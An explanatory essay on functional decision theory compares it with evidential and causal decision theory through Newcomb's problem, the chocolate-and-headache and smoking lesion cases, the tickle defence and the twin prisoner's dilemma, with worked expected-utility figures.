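# Chocolate and headaches, the twin prisoner's dilemma and predictive blackmail: the test problems for functional decision theory

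## Three theories of rational choice and the problem that divides them

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of how a rational agent should choose when she cannot be sure what the outcome of her choice will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein set it out in two 2017 papers. They offered it as a rival to the two leading theories, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT).

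In all three theories, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. The theories differ on what she should hold fixed when she imagines each act. The difference rarely matters in daily life, but it matters a great deal in thought experiments where somebody has predicted the agent's choice or reasons just as she does, or where her choice is a symptom of something she cannot change. FDT's defenders rest most of their case on these problems. The oldest of them, Newcomb's problem, best shows how the theories work.

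### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. To get the expected utility of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products.

The probability of an outcome can depend on the act chosen. In Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without any fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Whether she passes or fails, she would rather have had the fun (5 against 1, and −2 against −8), so she concludes that not studying dominates studying. One act dominates another if, holding certain facts fixed, it is never worse and sometimes better. Her mistake is to hold the exam result fixed, when studying makes a pass more likely. Suppose she is 90% confident of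 passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The probabilities, then, have to vary with the act, and the dispute is over how. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write expected utility in a form that leaves the question open:

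EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

Here a is an act, x is what the agent has observed, U(o) is the utility of an outcome o, and the sum runs over all outcomes. P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario in which the agent does a after observing x. In this formula, EDT, CDT and FDT differ only in how the hooked arrow is interpreted.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor, meaning an agent or process that forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast beforehand, has already studied her. It put the million in box B if and only if it expected her to one-box.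 Its forecasts have been right 99% of the time. The contents of both boxes are now fixed.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Much of the literature depends on the exact conditions of Newcomb's problem, which Neal (2026) sets out with unusual care in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. The predictor is equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. The agent has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might influence the forecast. She cares only about the money, in proportion to its amount, and only about this one occasion. Nothing she knows about herself, such as a first inclination towards one box, should alter her estimate of how likely the forecast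 is to be right, given her final choice.

By Neal's count the debate has run for fifty-seven years without a consensus.

### Evidential decision theory: condition on the act

EDT is the rule: choose the act that gives the highest expected utility conditional on your doing it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's notation,

EDT(P, x) = the a that maximises E(V | Obs = x, Act = a)

P is the agent's probability function, which encodes her beliefs. V is the utility of whatever outcome results, and E is its expected value, worked out with P. The vertical bar means "given that". Obs stands for what she observes and Act for what she does. So she adds "I do a" to her beliefs as though she had just learned it, lets all her other beliefs adjust, and looks at how well off she then expects to be. (If she is already certain that she won't do a, she has nothing to condition on, and the act drops out of the comparison.)

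In Newcomb's problem, learning that she has taken one box would make her 99% confident that box B is full:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent takes one box because doing so has a far higher conditional expectation. With these sums of money, one-boxing keeps its advantage as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, so the predictor doesn't have to be nearly infallible. Neal emphasizes this low threshold. A predictor who used ordinary statistical patterns among people could be accurate enough to make the theories disagree, so the problem doesn't require science fiction.

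### Causal decision theory: intervene on the act

Critics of EDT object that learning you have done something is different from doing it. Yudkowsky and Soares, who side with the critics here, imagine someone who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill but not both. If you learned that she took the $1, you would suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. But if she were to take the $1 instead of the $100, she would end up with $99 less. On the causal view, only the second kind of reasoning, about what an act would cause, should guide a choice.

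CDT accordingly is the rule: choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. There are several ways to make this exact. The most convenient comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents an act as an intervention on a causal model. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, writes options such as painting a wall red in the form do(X = x), read as "set the variable X to the value x". With that operator the formula becomes

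CDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

The new symbol G is a graph of the agent's beliefs about what causes what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For Newcomb's problem it has two branches:

```
Predisposition → Prediction → Box B → Payoff
Predisposition → Act → Payoff
```

The agent's predisposition to take one box or two is a common cause of her act and the prediction, so the act and the prediction are correlated even though neither causes the other.

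Conditioning on the act lets information flow along the arrows in both directions, from the act back to the predisposition and from there down to the contents of the box. The do operator blocks the backward route. Sjölander (2026) describes the mechanics in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. Each variable in a causal model has an equation that fixes its value from its causes. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation, substituting the chosen value wherever the variable occurs in the other equations, and recomputing. On the graph, this cuts the arrow from Predisposition to Act. Variables downstream of the act, here only the payoff, respond to the change, while the prediction and the box stay as they were.

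Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. Since the intervention leaves p alone,

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so she will usually have left box B empty, and the agent will usually get $1,000.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that the two calculations correspond to two ways of gathering data. EDT's numbers could be estimated by watching similar people face the boxes and recording what they took and what they got. CDT's numbers would require a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns people to one box or two and the predictor does not foresee the assignment. In the first study, the one-boxers get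 far more money. In the second, the two-boxers get $1,000 more on average. Both sides accept these results but disagree about which study bears on an agent who is about to choose for herself.

Two-boxers have a good argument that theirs does. Schwarz asks the reader to imagine a friend who has seen inside box B and can signal which choice would pay better. If the box is empty, the friend will signal "both". If it is full, she will also signal "both". An agent who knows what a fully informed well-wisher would advise seems to have no business doing otherwise, and the friend need not even exist. One-boxers point instead to the record: nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand, and the stated aim was to get as much money as possible. (Causal theorists have a standard answer, that the predictor has simply chosen to reward irrationality.)

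Neal defends two-boxing, with one exception. He thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in full. If such a simulation would be conscious, the agent cannot tell whether she is the person in front of the boxes or the simulation. Her decision might then cause the predictor to fill box B, so CDT also favours taking only that box.

### Functional decision theory: intervene on the decision procedure

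Yudkowsky and Soares argue for one-boxing without supposing that the agent might be a simulation. On their account, an agent runs a decision procedure, a rule that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns a choice. The same rule can run in more than one place. Someone who accurately forecasts her choice by modelling how she thinks has in effect run the same procedure and got the same output.

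Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too. The displays match because both calculators compute the same function, not because one display causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between events that vary with the output of the same computation, whether or not one causes the other.

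They use a few more cases to distinguish subjunctive dependence from similar relations. When a scribe in Paris writes down what a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, so causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the colours match but aren't linked, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one. A shared history may often explain why two devices compute the same thing, but it isn't necessary. Humans and aliens on different sides of the universe could have discovered arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree. The match doesn't have to be perfect either. A calculator can malfunction and a predictor can err, which weakens the dependence without removing it.

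FDT is then the rule: choose the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. Formally,

FDT(P, G, x) = the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(<u>P</u>, <u>G</u>, <u>x</u>) = a))

The expression on the left is the choice the agent ends up making. The similar expression inside the brackets is a variable in her model of the world, a name for "whatever my procedure returns, given these beliefs and observations"; the underlining marks it as a name. The graph G now records subjunctive dependence as well as causation. For Newcomb's problem it looks almost like the earlier one:

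```
Output of procedure → Prediction → Box B → Payoff
Output of procedure → Act → Payoff
```

The surgery is the same as in CDT, but it takes place one step further up. In the slogan of Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." If the agent sets the output to "one box", her body almost surely takes one box and box B is 99% likely to be full. If she sets it to "two boxes", box B is 99% likely to be empty. The expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, and she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing; on their own figures it should be $990,000.)

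The FDT agent gets the same numbers as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. The EDT agent expects the full box because one-boxing is evidence for it, while the FDT agent expects it because the prediction varies with the output she is choosing. She does not believe that any signal travels backwards in time.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent would not switch to two-boxing at the last moment, even though she is nearly certain that she will take one box, and therefore that box B is full, and could take box A as well. She never considers taking both boxes with the prediction left as it is. To imagine two-boxing, she has to imagine her procedure returning "two boxes", and in that scenario box B is probably empty. She rejects the dominance argument for the same reason. It holds the prediction fixed while her act varies, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows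 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. One-boxing comes out ahead if she instead holds fixed the match between prediction and act.

I think that reply shows only that dominance can't decide between the theories, since each has its own version of it. It doesn't establish which facts an agent should hold fixed, and a causal theorist will say that the contents of a closed box are about as fixed as any fact can be. FDT also has a problem that CDT does not. An FDT agent must suppose that a fixed function returns a different output from its actual one, which is impossible, and nobody has a full theory of how to do this.

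The verdict also depends on how the predictor works. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she builds a representation of the agent, on paper, in her head or in a computer, and uses it to make her forecast. A predictor who went by the agent's age and school grades might score well above chance, but her forecast would not obviously depend on the agent's procedure. The match between her forecast and the agent's choice would be more like the match between the calculators' colours.

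FDT also differs from CDT in how it treats the observation x. The other two theories condition on x, so the agent takes what she has seen as given and works out her prospects from there. In FDT's formula, x appears only in the name of the variable on which the agent intervenes. She asks what her procedure should return when it receives x as input, and she weighs the results across all the situations she might have been in, including those in which she would never have seen x.

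A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes illustrates this. The predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take only box B on seeing it full. Suppose the agent sees the million in box B. An EDT or CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. The FDT agent compares two outputs for the input "full". If the output is "one box", the predictor will probably have filled the box, and the expected value is $990,010 (assuming that the agent would take both boxes on finding B empty). If it is "two boxes", the agent would probably have found the box empty, and the expected value is $11,000. So she takes only box B and leaves behind $1,000 that she can see and could take. Many readers find this much harder to accept than one-boxing with a closed box. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent ranks whole policies, which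 specify what to do for each observation she might make.

### Where the theory came from

Both differences have a history on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Participants knew that Yudkowsky had a "timeless decision theory" but had not seen it written up. One of them, Wei Dai, posted an alternative on 13 August 2009, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai explains in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) that there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky's version appearing soon.

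Dai puts the reader in the position of a program S that receives an input X and must return an output Y. If S returns Y, any other program that calls S will receive Y. So will any program that calls a different subroutine that always agrees with S, and Dai calls effects of this second kind logical consequences. S chooses the output whose consequences it ranks highest, counting them everywhere they occur. It never explicitly revises its probabilities in light of X, which is why the idea was later named updateless decision theory. LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* page now defines it as choosing the policy that looks best by one's prior beliefs.

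Yudkowsky gave his own account a year later in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). He kept Pearl's causal graphs and added nodes for the outputs of abstract computations, including the agent's decision. FDT's defenders still use the paper's pattern of argument, which takes a problem on which CDT seems to fail and one on which EDT seems to fail, and derives the attractive answer to both from a single rule.

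FDT is the version written for academic philosophers. MIRI announced the first paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, on 18 March 2017, and Soares and Levinstein presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May. The paper describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's, and credits related ideas to philosophers including David Gauthier and Wolfgang Spohn. Yudkowsky and Soares drafted their longer paper first but released it second. According to MIRI's *New paper* announcement, *Cheating Death in Damascus* grew out of material cut from the longer paper's early drafts. The theory is called "functional" because it treats an agent as a mathematical function from goals and observations to acts. In May 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published Levinstein and Soares (2020) under the title *Cheating Death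 in Damascus*.

### Why the argument runs through test problems

Most choices give no reason to prefer any of the three theories. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, conditioning on the act, intervening on the act and intervening on the procedure that produced it all yield the same expected utility under one condition. Apart from that procedure, everything correlated with the act is correlated with it because the act causes it. For example, if studying is correlated with passing the exam only because studying helps, all three methods give the student an expected utility of 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying, so she studies.

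A lifetime of such choices would leave followers of the three theories equally well off. The theories differ only in cases where the act is correlated with something it does not cause, and these cases are so rare or strange that philosophers mostly have to invent them. Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other two, but EDT and FDT recommend the same choice and give the same figures, $990,000 and $11,000. Separating EDT from FDT takes a problem in which the act is a sign of something bad that neither the act nor the agent's decision procedure helps bring about.

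## Chocolate and headaches: when the act is only a symptom

The philosopher Huw Price described such a problem in 1991, in *Agency and probabilistic causality*. Migraine sufferers have noticed that attacks tend to follow eating chocolate, and they assume that the chocolate causes them. Price imagines that doctors have instead found a hidden bodily state that makes people want chocolate and later gives them a migraine. The chocolate itself does no harm, so a chocolate lover who gave it up would have just as many headaches and less pleasure.

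*Egan and Agents*, a paper that proposes a modified form of EDT, calls the chocolate lover Coco. It suggests that any intelligent person without training in decision theory would tell Coco to eat. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because eating would be a sign that Coco is in the pre-migraine state, and he cares far more about avoiding the migraine than about the chocolate. The philosopher David Lewis called this sort of choice "managing the news". Abstaining would give Coco more reason to expect no migraine, but it wouldn't help prevent one.

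But Price was defending EDT, and he questioned whether someone who is still deciding can treat his own abstaining as evidence in this way. So it was disputed from the start whether EDT tells Coco to abstain.

### The example in numbers

Suppose one person in five is in the state on a given day. Of the people in the state, 90% eat chocolate, compared with 30% of everyone else. Whatever they eat, 90% of the people in the state get a headache, compared with 10% of everyone else. Coco values chocolate at +10 and a headache at −100.

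Out of 100 people, 20 are in the state and 18 of those eat chocolate. The other 80 are not in the state, and 24 of them eat it. So 18 of the 42 eaters are in the state (43%), compared with 2 of the 58 abstainers (3%). An eater therefore has a 44.3% chance of a headache and an abstainer a 12.8% chance. EDT uses these conditional probabilities:

Eating: 10 − 0.443 × 100 = −34.3

Abstaining: 0 − 0.128 × 100 = −12.8

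Coco abstains. If he follows CDT, he reasons that his choice cannot put him in the state or take him out of it. His chance of a headache is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% either way:

Eating: 10 − 0.26 × 100 = −16

Abstaining: 0 − 0.26 × 100 = −26

He eats. The difference of 10 is simply the value of the chocolate, and it would be the same however common the state was.

FDT gives the same figures as CDT. On its graph the output of Coco's decision procedure affects what he does, but no arrow leads from that output to the bodily state:

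```
Output of procedure → Act → Payoff
Bodily state → Act
Bodily state → Headache → Payoff
```

Coco's bodily state does not run his decision procedure and, unlike Newcomb's predictor, contains no model of it. So if he imagines the procedure returning "abstain" instead of "eat", he has no reason to imagine his body in a different state.

In this population the abstainers are better off than the eaters, averaging −12.8 against −34.3, much as the one-boxers are richer than the two-boxers. Someone who defends one-boxing only on the ground that one-boxers are richer ought to tell Coco to abstain. Defenders of FDT need to compare instead what a person picked at random can expect if she is turned into one type or the other. She can expect −16 as an eater and −26 as an abstainer. The abstainers did well because so few of them were in the state to begin with. A person picked at random and turned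 into a one-boxer before the predictor studies her can expect $990,000.

### The smoking lesion

Yudkowsky and Soares use an older case with the same structure, the smoking lesion, which they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent can't tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

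The figures match those in Newcomb's problem, and EDT and CDT treat the two problems the same way. The earlier calculations still hold if "has the lesion" replaces "is disposed to take two boxes" and "dies" replaces "box B is empty". EDT recommends refraining and CDT recommends smoking. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must therefore either one-box and refrain or two-box and smoke. Causal theorists use this link to argue against one-boxing. They say that refraining is plainly silly and that one-boxing is the same mistake.

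FDT avoids the forced choice because it uses different graphs for the two problems. The predictor's forecast depends on the output of the agent's procedure, so she one-boxes, but the cancer does not depend on that output, so she smokes. Cases like Coco's strengthen the argument for FDT mainly by showing that its agent does both.

The graph is awkward to spell out, though, because the lesion works by changing what people like, and an agent's likes are among the inputs to her decision procedure. If she knew her own tastes, she would know whether she had the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suppose that she doesn't know whether she has the lesion and values smoking at $1,000, or lacks it and values smoking at −$1. The version of her that likes smoking controls her body only if she has the lesion. If p is her probability of having it, that version finds that the output "smoke" adds p ×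 $1,000 to her expected utility, so she smokes as long as p is above zero.

So in a population of such agents, everyone with the lesion would smoke and nobody else would. Smoking would then be a near-certain sign of fatal cancer, and an FDT agent with the lesion would still smoke. She accepts the evidence but doesn't count it as a reason to refrain, because refraining wouldn't remove the lesion.

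FDT's defenders have told the story in other ways. Yudkowsky used chewing gum and throat abscesses in 2010. Arbital's *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* is about a parasitic disease that makes people enjoy petting kittens, and it recommends petting the kitten on the same grounds. It also notes that people do not know themselves perfectly, and that logical decision theory, the wider family that includes FDT, had no formal account of an agent who is unsure of her own desires. The two-version model of the smoker handles one simple case of this uncertainty.

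Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the smoking lesion "badly confused", think it treats EDT unfairly, and advise philosophers to abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion, and an agent who relied on that correlation would be mistaken. Her statistics could be accurate only if the people around her made decisions in some other way and she didn't know it. Soares and Levinstein replaced the problem with XOR blackmail, a case about a letter and termites in which the agent knows her own desires.

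The same complaint applies to the chocolate example. The figures of 90% and 30% describe people who eat chocolate when they feel like it. Suppose instead that everyone has read the medical news and follows EDT. If they all eat, eating is not a sign of anything, and each has good reason to keep eating. If they all abstain, there are no eaters to observe, so an EDT agent has to estimate an eater's chance of a headache some other way.

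### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known defence of EDT against such cases in the early 1980s. The bodily state gets Coco to eat by making him want chocolate, and he can feel this craving before he decides. The craving is already evidence that he has the state. Once he has noticed it, eating gives him no further evidence of the state, so he may as well eat.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains the name. Imagine that someone facing Newcomb's boxes feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put in the million. The tickle tells her all she needs to know, and her own choice adds no further evidence. Eells argued that an agent doesn't need a literal tickle. A common cause can affect her act only through her beliefs and desires, because in decision theory these are what determine the act. Let C be the common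 cause, A the act, and T a full description of her beliefs and desires. Then

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Among people with the same beliefs and desires, in other words, those with the cause are no more likely to perform the act than those without it. Probabilistic independence is symmetrical, so it follows that

P(C | T and A) = P(C | T and not A)

An agent who knows T therefore learns nothing about the cause from what she does, and EDT gives her the same advice as CDT.

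Adding the craving to the chocolate example shows how the defence works. Suppose everyone in the state craves chocolate, as do a quarter of the others, and that 90% of people with the craving eat some, compared with 10% of people without it. The original figures still hold, since 90% of the people in the state eat chocolate, as do 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% of the others. Of 100 people, 40 have the craving, and half of them are in the state.

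| What Coco notices | Chance of a headache | Value of eating | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A craving | 50% | −40 | −50 |
| No craving | 10% | 0 | −10 |

Noticing the craving raises Coco's chance of a headache from 26% to 50%. But this happens before he chooses, and EDT now favours eating by 10 whichever row he is in.

This holds only if the state influences eating entirely through the craving. Suppose that among people with the craving, 90% of those in the state eat but only 70% of the rest do. (If one in six of the people without a craving eats, the population figures are again 90% and 30%.) A craver who eats now has a 56% chance of being in the state, and a craver who abstains has a 25% chance. The expected payoff is −45 for eating and −30 for abstaining, so EDT recommends that Coco abstain even though he has noticed his craving. A survey that recorded only who was in the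 state and who ate chocolate would give the same results for this version and the earlier one. With these payoffs, EDT recommends abstaining whenever Coco's probability of being in the state is more than 12.5 percentage points higher if he eats than if he abstains.

Neal suggests that the lesion might bypass an agent's beliefs and desires by affecting which decision theory she follows. She could then know all her tastes and still learn something from her choice. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, finds this absurd because the lesion also leads people to smoke who have no idea that they are in a smoking lesion problem. Khan reports that Eells similarly thought that whatever makes a person rational, such as her training and genes, would far outweigh any effect of the common cause on her decision rule.

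These replies seem right about any plausible disease. A philosopher can still stipulate that the lesion works through the decision rule, but a lesion so closely tied to how people decide starts to resemble a predictor.

Another difficulty is how an agent gets to know all her beliefs and desires. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent leans towards the option that looks better and treats her own leaning as fresh evidence. Khan reports that, on this model, an evidentialist who starts out undecided about Newcomb's boxes will most probably end up taking only one, whereas Eells had expected her to take both. Simon Huttegger repaired the model by letting the act lose its value as evidence while the agent deliberates. The repaired model leads to two-boxing, although Huttegger accepts that the process may stop short when, for example, a predictor knows the agent better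 than she knows herself. Khan then applied the repaired model to Death in Damascus, a problem in which each option looks worse as soon as the agent leans towards it, and found that whether EDT ends up agreeing with CDT depends on the exact path of deliberation.

### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, proposed a different repair: an agent should choose a "ratifiable" option, one she would still prefer after deciding on it. In the chocolate example, suppose the decision is correlated with the bodily state but carrying it out gives no further evidence about that state. If Coco has decided to abstain, his chance of a headache is 12.8%. He then expects −2.8 from eating and −12.8 from abstaining, so abstaining is not ratifiable. If he has decided to eat, he expects −34.3 from eating and −44.3 from abstaining, so eating is ratifiable and he should eat.

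In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) are sceptical of such a requirement, partly because it rules out every option in some problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that both repairs also make EDT two-box in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who relies on them therefore agrees with CDT about both the chocolate and the boxes. Anyone who was drawn to EDT because it wins the million in Newcomb's problem loses that advantage.

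Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that the two repairs are essentially the same. Each imitates causal reasoning by holding fixed some variable that accounts for the misleading correlation. Vassend accepts that this works for a gene that causes both smoking and cancer, but argues that it fails in certain everyday situations where the best act won't influence the outcome one wants.

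### A case the tickle defence doesn't touch

Isaacs and Levinstein (Levinstein also helped develop FDT) constructed a case to show that EDT still manages the news. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. If it lands tails, they will torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and green with 90% probability if heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

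Paying can't affect the coin, but it makes red lights more common, so each one is weaker evidence of tails. In one version of the case, the two lights differ in brightness, so no two sightings are exactly alike. When John sees red in this version, he has a 90% chance of torture given that he doesn't pay and an 86.7% chance given that he does. An EDT agent who dreads torture enough will pay the dollar, while CDT and FDT agents will keep it.

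No craving or tickle could remove this correlation, because it depends on what John actually chooses. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratifiability requirement would probably change EDT's verdict. They compare paying to the following arrangement. A company warns its customers the day before each migraine and, for an extra fee, adds some false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. The fee would be wasted, because nobody would have fewer migraines. An EDT agent would not pay it, but she would be glad to learn that she had paid it in the past, and in John's case paying now is evidence of having paid before.

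So even if the tickle defence saves EDT from telling Coco to abstain, the general charge of managing the news survives.

### Defending EDT without a tickle

Some defenders of EDT think that it gives the right answer about smoking without any repair. *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, an essay from the LessWrong community, distinguishes between not smoking and deciding not to smoke in order to avoid cancer. Not smoking because you dislike tobacco is good news about your health, but refraining only for fear of cancer when you like tobacco is neutral news, because the problem implies that people who give up smoking despite enjoying it die just as often as those who carry on. So an EDT agent who likes tobacco should condition on deciding not to smoke in order to avoid cancer, see that this leaves her chance of cancer unchanged, and smoke.

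The argument does not apply to Newcomb's problem. An accurate predictor foresees the agent's choice whatever her reasons, so taking one box is still evidence that the opaque box contains the money. If the argument works, EDT recommends both smoking and one-boxing, the combination that FDT's defenders claim as an advantage of their theory.

One reader objected that EDT cannot express the difference between seeing something happen and making it happen. Olympic sprinters are likely to wear gold medals, but putting on a gold medal won't make anybody run faster. Another reader replied that the decision to put on a medal is an event one can condition on, and that this decision isn't correlated with speed. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent has the right conditional probability. In the essay, the agent gets it from the stipulation that smoking is harmless, which is a causal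 fact. An agent who knew only the correlation would lack that assurance, and the essay accepts that she ought to refrain from smoking.

*Egan and Agents* also uses causal knowledge to repair EDT, but more openly. To compare his options, Coco has to imagine both eating and abstaining, and draw a conclusion about his body from each. He knows in advance that one of these conclusions will be misleading, the one from abstaining if he is in the state and the one from eating if he isn't. The paper recommends that, when deciding, he pretend the state is equally probable whether he eats or abstains. The only difference left between his options is then the chocolate, so he should eat it.

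### Accepting the verdict

An evidentialist can also accept the unpopular answer, as the LessWrong essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* does for a puzzle called Newcomb's Soda. Each subject in an experiment has drunk one of two sodas without knowing which. One gives people an unconscious taste for chocolate ice cream, and whoever drank it will receive $1,000,000. The other gives them a taste for vanilla and carries no prize. The subjects then choose an ice cream, and anyone who chooses vanilla gets an extra $1,000. CDT recommends vanilla, as does FDT if the soda neither runs nor models the subject's decision procedure. The essay recommends chocolate, since choosing it is evidence that the subject will receive the million.

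The essay's argument begins with determinism. If the past fixes everything we do, our choices don't change the future any more than they change the past. A choice only shows which pasts and futures are still possible. The essay describes a game with two buttons and an infallible predictor. According to the predictor, everyone who presses A carries a gene for living to 100, and everyone who presses B carries a gene that leads to death from cancer at about 40. Most people would press A, and would even pay to do so, though they can't change their genes. The essay argues that one-boxers in particular have no good reason to treat the buttons differently from the boxes.

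The essay puts a limit on this. An infallible prediction applies to your own choice, but a study's findings apply to it only if the people studied resemble those who will choose knowing the results. If the earlier subjects had not known that soda and ice cream were connected, the essay would recommend vanilla. It also describes a game in which carriers of the good gene mostly press A without thinking, while the carriers of the bad gene who press A do so after evidential reasoning. In that game, reaching A by such reasoning would be a sign of the bad gene.

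That limit leaves much less to disagree about. The survey of chocolate eaters covers people who had never heard of the bodily state, so by the essay's own standard Coco may eat. He should abstain only if the correlation also holds among people who know everything he knows and think it over as he does. Yudkowsky and Soares made nearly the same point when they complained that the EDT agent's statistics are false. The evidentialist and the FDT agent can still disagree only when the correlation does hold among such people. The evidentialist then abstains, while the FDT agent considers why the correlation holds and eats unless it depends on the decision procedure itself.

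### Two offers to be bound

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, using only CDT's own standards, that one-boxing differs from abstaining from smoking. They credit the argument to Yudkowsky's earlier paper. Someone offers a CDT agent two binding contracts. The first commits her to taking one box and takes effect before the predictor makes a forecast. The second commits her to not smoking and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would eagerly sign the first and refuse the second, an observation for which they cite the philosopher Simon Burgess.

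Signing the first contract causes the predictor to fill the box. On the earlier figures, this raises the agent's expectation from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract. The chocolate equivalent of the second contract would bind her to abstain. Signing it would do nothing to her body and would only lower her expected utility from −16 to −26, so she wouldn't sign unless somebody paid her at least 10.

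Yudkowsky and Soares infer that the chocolate problem and Newcomb's problem must differ in a way that matters to the decision, despite Gibbard and Harper's argument that the two should be treated alike. Burgess, a causal theorist, accepts that a rational agent would commit in advance to taking one box, and would take both if she had missed the chance to commit. On that view, the agent can influence the prediction only until the predictor makes it, but she can never influence the bodily state that causes the headaches. So a causal theorist can agree that one-boxing is not the same mistake as giving up chocolate and still hold that it is a mistake.

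## The twin prisoner's dilemma: when another agent reasons as you do

In Burgess's answer, the agent can influence the forecast only until the predictor makes it. The twin prisoner's dilemma involves two people who think alike, with no predictor to make a forecast.

In any prisoner's dilemma, two people separately decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Nozick's 1969 paper on Newcomb's problem already mentioned a version in which the two are twins. Yudkowsky and Soares use one as their opening example. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and her twin faces the same choice with the roles reversed:

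| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The two agents sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They know they reason in the same way from the same considerations. Each cares only about her own money.

A CDT agent treats her twin's choice as fixed. Whatever probability she assigns to her twin cooperating, she expects $1,000 more from defecting than from cooperating, just as she expected $1,000 more from taking both boxes, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each leaves with $1,000.

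If an EDT agent learned that she had cooperated, she would expect her twin to have cooperated too, and likewise for defecting. She therefore compares the $1,000,000 she would get if both cooperate with the $1,000 she would get if both defect, and cooperates.

An FDT agent treats the two acts as results of one decision procedure:

```
Output of procedure → Agent's act → Payoff
Output of procedure → Twin's act → Payoff
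```

If the procedure returns "cooperate", both agents cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If it returns "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates, without assuming that her act causes anything in the other room.

### How alike the twins must be

Hardly anybody has a perfect twin. Suppose the agent thinks that, whichever option she takes, the other person will take the same one with probability p. The expected values conditional on each act are then

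Cooperating: p × $1,000,000

Defecting: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, that is, when p is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for Newcomb's predictor. At p = 0.6, the expected payoff is $600,000 for cooperating and $401,000 for defecting.

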